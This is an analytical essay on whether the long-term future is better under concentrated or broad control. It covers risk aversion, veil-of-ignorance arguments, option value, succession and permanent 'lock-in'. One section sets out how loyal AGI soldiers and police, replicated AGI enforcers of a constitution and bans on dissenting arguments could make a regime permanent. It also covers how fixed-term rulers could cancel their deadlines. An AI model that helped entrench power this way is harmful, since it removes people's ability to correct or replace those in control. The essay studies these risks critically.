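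The model is speculative, and Wilkinson acknowledges that endless growth may be physically impossible. But he thinks we probably don't know that it is, and a small probability that the model is right would be enough to leave concentrated and broad control with no expected values to compare, even if broad control were slightly better in every possible case.

Some kinds of sensitivity to risk would make the options comparable again, but r(p) = p² would not. With tails like those of the Cauchy distribution, it makes the contribution of very good futures finite but leaves the contribution of very bad futures infinite, so every option scores minus infinity. To compare the options, the chooser would need to be risk-averse about extreme gains and risk-seeking about extreme losses. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend expected value theory. He argues that many existing extensions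 fail for realistic options, but that a stronger one may succeed.

### Choosing risks for other people

The example so far has one chooser with one attitude to risk. But the future affects everyone, and people who agree about the odds and values may still disagree about whether to take the bet.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed that principles of justice are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Suppose the percentages in the running example are shares of a population instead of probabilities. In one society, 30% of people have lives worth 1, 60% have lives worth 0 and 10% have lives worth −0.5. In the other, everyone's life is worth 0.2. For someone with an equal chance of being anyone, choosing between the two societies is the same as choosing between the gamble and the certain outcome.

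Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected utility and so prefers the unequal society, which has an expected utility of 0.25, to the equal one, which has 0.20. Rawls's chooser follows maximin and prefers the equal society. Buchak argues for a position in between, in which everyone's interests count, but those of the worse off count more. With her risk function set to r(p) = p², the unequal society scores −0.005, below the equal society's 0.20.

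Critics dispute Buchak's step from attitudes to risk to conclusions about justice. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), Weithman rejects her assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's approach recommends some choices that go against everyone's preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

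Buchak also thinks that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. We don't know how future people feel about risk, so by the same reasoning we should refuse the bet on concentrated control.

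Pettigrew thinks the principle goes too far, since it would let a one in a million chance that someone is very risk-averse determine the choice. He would average people's attitudes and give the risk-averse extra weight. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader, who can't consult them, must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though five would go on and only three would turn back.

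A small minority could decide the running bet under this approach. Suppose some people have r(p) = p² and everyone else is risk-neutral. If the risk-averse group has a share x of the total weight, concentrated control scores 0.25 − 0.255x, which falls below 0.2 once x exceeds about 20%. If risk-averse people get extra weight, they could prevail with less than 20% of the population.

Mogensen doubts that this method respects people's attitudes. Suppose two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. With r(p) = p², the flip is worth 2.75 to each, so both would refuse it. But the flip is certain to raise total wellbeing from 10 to 11, so applying their shared attitude to the total favors accepting it. Applying the attitude to each person's own prospects avoids this result, but Mogensen argues that this approach fails for people who may never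 exist, since they have no level of wellbeing in futures where they don't exist.

The choice may also affect future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a parent whose child would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb and inclined to take risks in a city. If the child's own attitude should decide the matter, the parent should choose the city even if life there is slightly worse, just because a child raised there would mind the risks less. A ruler could similarly raise people to be inclined to take risks and then cite their approval of the gamble.

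A more direct objection is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best explanation of the climbing example is a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people without their consent, although they don't claim that the duty exists. Such a duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, whatever the patient's general attitude to risk.

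Someone who accepts such a duty can agree that 0.25 is more than 0.20 and still refuse to put one person in charge. Forethought likewise allows that taking large risks on behalf of other people may be very wrong even when the prospect is better. But future people can't consent to broad control either, and it avoids the objection in the example only because its result is certain. If broad control also risked a future worth −0.5, living people could at least vote on whether to accept that risk, but people born later would have no more say than under a sole ruler.

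## What changes when the choice cannot be undone

People have no say in decisions made before they were born, but they can sometimes reverse them. Successors could undo much of what the autocrats in the growth studies did, so good and bad reigns partly offset each other.

Suppose again that half of all people would create a future worth 0.8 if they were in charge, and the other half a future worth 0. If ten randomly chosen people each rule for a tenth of the time, and the future is worth the average of their reigns, its expected value is 0.4 and its variance is 0.016. With a single permanent ruler, the expected value is the same but the variance is ten times as large. Taking turns therefore reduces the variance as much as ruling together does.

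Sah thought repeated draws could explain why outside observers judged the Soviet economy's performance remarkably good in some periods, even though its cumulative record was disappointing. A highly centralised economy would tend to have both good and bad spells.

Succession narrows the range less when rulers choose their own successors. In the earlier example, where a good boss picks a good successor 80% of the time and a bad boss does so 40% of the time, 100 successive reigns narrow the range only about as much as 43 independent ones. If the figures are 95% and 5%, 100 reigns narrow it about as much as six independent ones.

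### When one bad ruler is enough

Averaging the reigns assumes that each ruler starts afresh. In Sah's account, leaders inherit the physical and human capital their predecessors left, and a society's performance may collapse if that capital falls below some threshold. His example is a country that loses its credit rating. Projects stop, borrowing stays expensive for years, and industry and finance suffer lasting damage. One bad dictator can push a society below the threshold within a few periods, and the good rulers who follow may be unable to restore it.

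Suppose one person in ten would be bad enough to ruin a country permanently if they ruled alone, and that a council of three ruins it only if at least two members are that bad. The chance of ruin in each reign is 10% for a lone ruler and 2.8% for a council. After ten reigns, the country has a 35% chance of having escaped ruin under lone rulers and a 75% chance under councils. Even if lone rulers and councils performed equally well on average in countries that had not yet been ruined, countries with lone rulers would fall further behind over time.

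A threshold also makes succession dangerous. Ten lone rulers in turn have a 65% chance of ruining the country, while one permanent ruler has a 10% chance. Someone who worried only about ruin might therefore prefer a permanent ruler to a series of temporary ones. But permanent rule also preserves everything else about that ruler, including faults a successor could easily have corrected.

### How control could become permanent

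In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat a feature of the future as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. By this definition, a dictator's course is locked in if the dictator almost certainly won't change it, even though they could. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

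Finnveden and colleagues argue that technology could remove the usual reasons regimes end. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

| What has changed or ended regimes | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from outside | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A single world power |
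| Death of leaders | Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI that never ages |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one happen | AI soldiers and police that stay loyal |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Having already made every major invention |

Death may matter less than the table suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Disloyalty may be a bigger obstacle to lasting rule, because every past ruler has depended on human supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that religions and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions without changing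 them. A regime with AI supporters could copy their loyalty in the same way.

A world power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, then put the AGI in charge of all military and police machines. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all. The power could then restart an original copy and ask it what the constitution meant whenever that was in doubt. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

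The AGI's own values might change as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many copies of the AGI with slightly different backgrounds judge each case separately and taking a majority vote, which would remove random errors. If one argument kept changing the copies' minds, the regime could ban that argument or stop all progress in philosophy. This would block bad arguments, but it would also block good ones that showed the regime's values were mistaken.

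A ruler might not need to control people, because future technology could let a regime design new people who approve of it. Control could also become irreversible before any of these technologies exists. Leaders whose power is secure for ten years can use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Broad control could become permanent too. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first settle them could keep them indefinitely, whether there are two such groups or a billion.

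### Doubts that anything lasts so long

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in is possible. They think a society could probably be made stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens, but they can't rule out every way an AGI's values might drift. Forethought goes further and considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson is sceptical of lock-in because firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep altering it and it "consistently rots". He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. But a regime that lasted that long would already have decided how to use a vast amount of resources, and Finnveden and colleagues count anything that lasts millions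 of years as lock-in if it greatly affects the value of the future.

Hanson's examples of change also come from a world full of rivals. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change. Competition could still end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. Karnofsky says he is far from confident about any of this.

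*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and ignores institutions, which can sustain a variety of values without permanent war. The objection is a reason to think lock-in is avoidable, but doesn't show that people will build such institutions in time.

### What waiting is worth

If control might become permanent, it matters whether people have to choose now. Suppose a candidate for permanent sole control has a 30% chance of creating a future worth 1 and a 70% chance of creating one worth 0. Broad control would lead to a future worth 0.2. If the choice is now or never, giving the candidate control has the higher expected value, 0.30 against 0.20.

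Now suppose that broad control can continue for a while, and that during this time everyone will learn whether the candidate is good. A good candidate then takes over, and otherwise broad control continues. The expected value of waiting is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The extra 0.14 is the option value, the worth of keeping the choice open until more is known. It comes entirely from the 70% of cases in which the candidate is bad and the future is worth 0.2 instead of 0. Even people who favour the gamble should therefore wait if they can, and risk-averse people gain more from waiting.

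This assumes that the delay itself loses no value. A century is a ten-millionth of a billion years, so the delay may lose very little if the future is long. A bigger danger is that the option disappears, for example if someone else seizes power. If the future is then worth 0, waiting is better if the option has more than about a 68% chance of surviving, because 0.68 × 0.44 is about 0.30. With a 1% chance of losing the option each year, people could wait 38 years before the two choices were equally good. With a 0.1% chance, they could wait about 380 years.

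Losing the option may not be so bad. If the candidate's death would leave broad control in place at 0.2, waiting would be better as long as the candidate had more than a 42% chance of surviving.

People may also learn only part of the truth. Suppose a test is equally accurate for good and bad candidates. In the last column, a lost option again counts as 0.

| How often the test is right | Chance that a candidate who passes is good | Value of waiting | Survival chance needed |
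|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 68% |
| 90% | 79% | 0.40 | 75% |
| 80% | 63% | 0.36 | 82% |
| 70% | 50% | 0.33 | 92% |
| 60% | 39% | 0.30 | 100% |

In the last row, the test is too inaccurate to be worth waiting for. Even a candidate who fails it has a 22% chance of being good, which makes handing over control slightly better than keeping broad control, so the result would never change the decision. In this example, a test is useful only if it is right more than about 63% of the time.

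If good candidates always pass and half of the bad ones talk their way through, waiting is worth 0.37.

The example also assumes that people can move from broad to concentrated control but not back. If groups had already divided the galaxies and could defend them forever, choosing broad control would be just as final. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever arrangement people can still change. Forethought uses the word "viatopia" for a world that could guide itself towards the best outcomes before anyone knows what they are. Such a world would plausibly have little risk of catastrophe and many futures still open.

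### Correcting errors

So far, broad control has had a fixed value of 0.2, but an old argument for sharing power is that it lets a society discover its mistakes and improve. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we can trust an opinion only if others are free to contest it, since nobody is infallible. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper asked how institutions could stop bad rulers from doing too much damage and let citizens remove them without bloodshed. He thought Plato had been wrong to focus on who should rule.

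Correcting errors could matter enormously if one serious flaw is enough to ruin a future. In the earlier five-factor model, a society that scores 0.5 on every factor doubles its value each time it raises one score to 1. It is worth 0.25 after three such corrections and 1 after all five. If it locked in its values after the third, it would lose three quarters of what it could have achieved, even though it had improved eightfold.

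*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues against locking in the moral opinions of any group, including the whole of humanity today. It uses the hypothetical example of the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago.

#### Majorities can entrench errors too

*What is lock in* describes Toby Ord's category of "desired dystopia", which covers worlds that people want even though they are misguided and could have achieved far more. Nobody in such a world would vote to leave it.

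Technology could make moral errors more likely to become permanent. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Forethought raises the possibility that moral progress works the same way. If so, parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress even without a dictator. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of giving up a particular moral error. The error then has about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty generations. If designing children's values cuts that 10% to 0.1%, the error's chance of surviving rises to about 95%. Adults might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt a belief, perhaps under pressure to prove their loyalty.

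This reply shows that having many controllers isn't enough to correct errors. The controllers must also be able to change their minds, and new people must be able to disagree with old ones.

#### Rivalry or drift may remove the option

A society that waits may drift into the kind of evolutionary future Assadi describes. In Karnofsky's version, the most productive and aggressive beings fill the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. A commenter on *How to make the future better* worried that philosophical progress could more easily go wrong in a decentralised and competitive world. In that case, people's judgment would get worse while they waited.

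The obvious remedy is an authority strong enough to limit competition while people think. MacAskill has called this the "lock-in paradox", because society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger that such an authority could itself freeze society's values. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under a central power than under competition alone.

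Both dangers lower the chance that the option survives, but nobody in this dispute estimates by how much, so it remains a matter of judgment whether that chance is above or below the 68% in the example.

#### A secure ruler may change their mind

A ruler whose power is permanent could still change their values. Forethought allows that a world dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, which would leave many futures possible.

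In the example, suppose a bad ruler has some chance of reforming and then creating a future worth 1. Broad control is worth 0.2, so appointing a bad candidate is equally good if that chance is 20%. If the chance is higher, even a candidate known to be bad is worth appointing, and waiting gains nothing. Whether this reply succeeds therefore depends on whether secure rulers improve, which is disputed.

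Forethought expects a dictatorship to make reflection less likely, partly because a dictator never has to meet an opponent. A dictator who might live forever would also have more to gain from keeping power, and superintelligent advisers could explain how.

A bad ruler who handed power back would help less than one who reformed. Even if every bad ruler handed power back before doing lasting harm, giving a ruler control would only be worth 0.44, the same as waiting.

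### Temporary and limited power

Several proposals are meant to provide some of the benefits of strong leadership without making it permanent. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) similarly recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. The limit could be 20 years, or a set amount of computation, since far more might happen in a year with AI than happens now.

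Its main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. Knowing that the first agreements were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat's members had little reason to fear that one of them would use the interim period to take over the world. A ruler with great power for a fixed term could use that power to cancel the deadline. Suppose the candidate in the example gets a short trial. A good ruler stays on and a bad one must leave, but the bad one has a probability e of refusing successfully, in which case the future is worth 0. If the trial does no other harm,

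value of a trial = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (1 − e) × 0.2 = 0.44 − 0.14e.

A trial is never worse than handing over permanent control at once, which is worth 0.30. The more broad control is worth, the less favourably a trial compares with it. If broad control is worth 0.4, a trial is better only if e, the chance that a bad ruler stays after the trial, is below about 64%. If a bad ruler who stayed would create a future worth −1 instead of 0, e would have to be below about 18%. Lock-in escape velocity is a reason to expect a high e, because a ruler may be able to use a ten-year term to secure the next twenty years.

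A trial may also reveal too little, because a ruler whom others can still remove has a reason to behave well. A patient ruler could wait until removal was impossible before abusing power. Still, a trial could expose faults that no examination would, since many people behave differently once they have power.

Limiting what a ruler controls could help more than limiting their term. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it, so that no one person can use it to seize power. Such limits keep e low, but they also end the ruler's sole control, so anyone who wanted a lone ruler because they act decisively would get less decisive action.

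AGI could also enforce the limits. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AGI enforcing such a constitution could remove a ruler on the last day of the term, even against the ruler's will. But the approved routes would be permanent. If the founders wrongly excluded digital minds from voting, for example, those minds might never be able to correct the mistake.

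Some decisions can wait. Forethought proposes delaying space settlement, perhaps by requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that we can predict the effects of such measures. A space treaty signed now might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could later help to write, and protecting democracies could backfire if they then settled space immediately. A renewal clause would address the worry about the treaty, as long as countries could still let it lapse.

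Delay also requires rivals to hold back together. Forethought thinks the United States and China might both prefer to slow a very rapid advance in AI, and that each could watch the other and respond if it sped up. It argues that a country should much prefer a guaranteed 80% of an enormous amount of resources to an 80% chance of getting all of it. That is persuasive if the country's leaders value extra resources less the more they have. If they value each additional galaxy as much as the last, the two options are equally good, and slightly overestimating their chances of winning would be enough to make them race.
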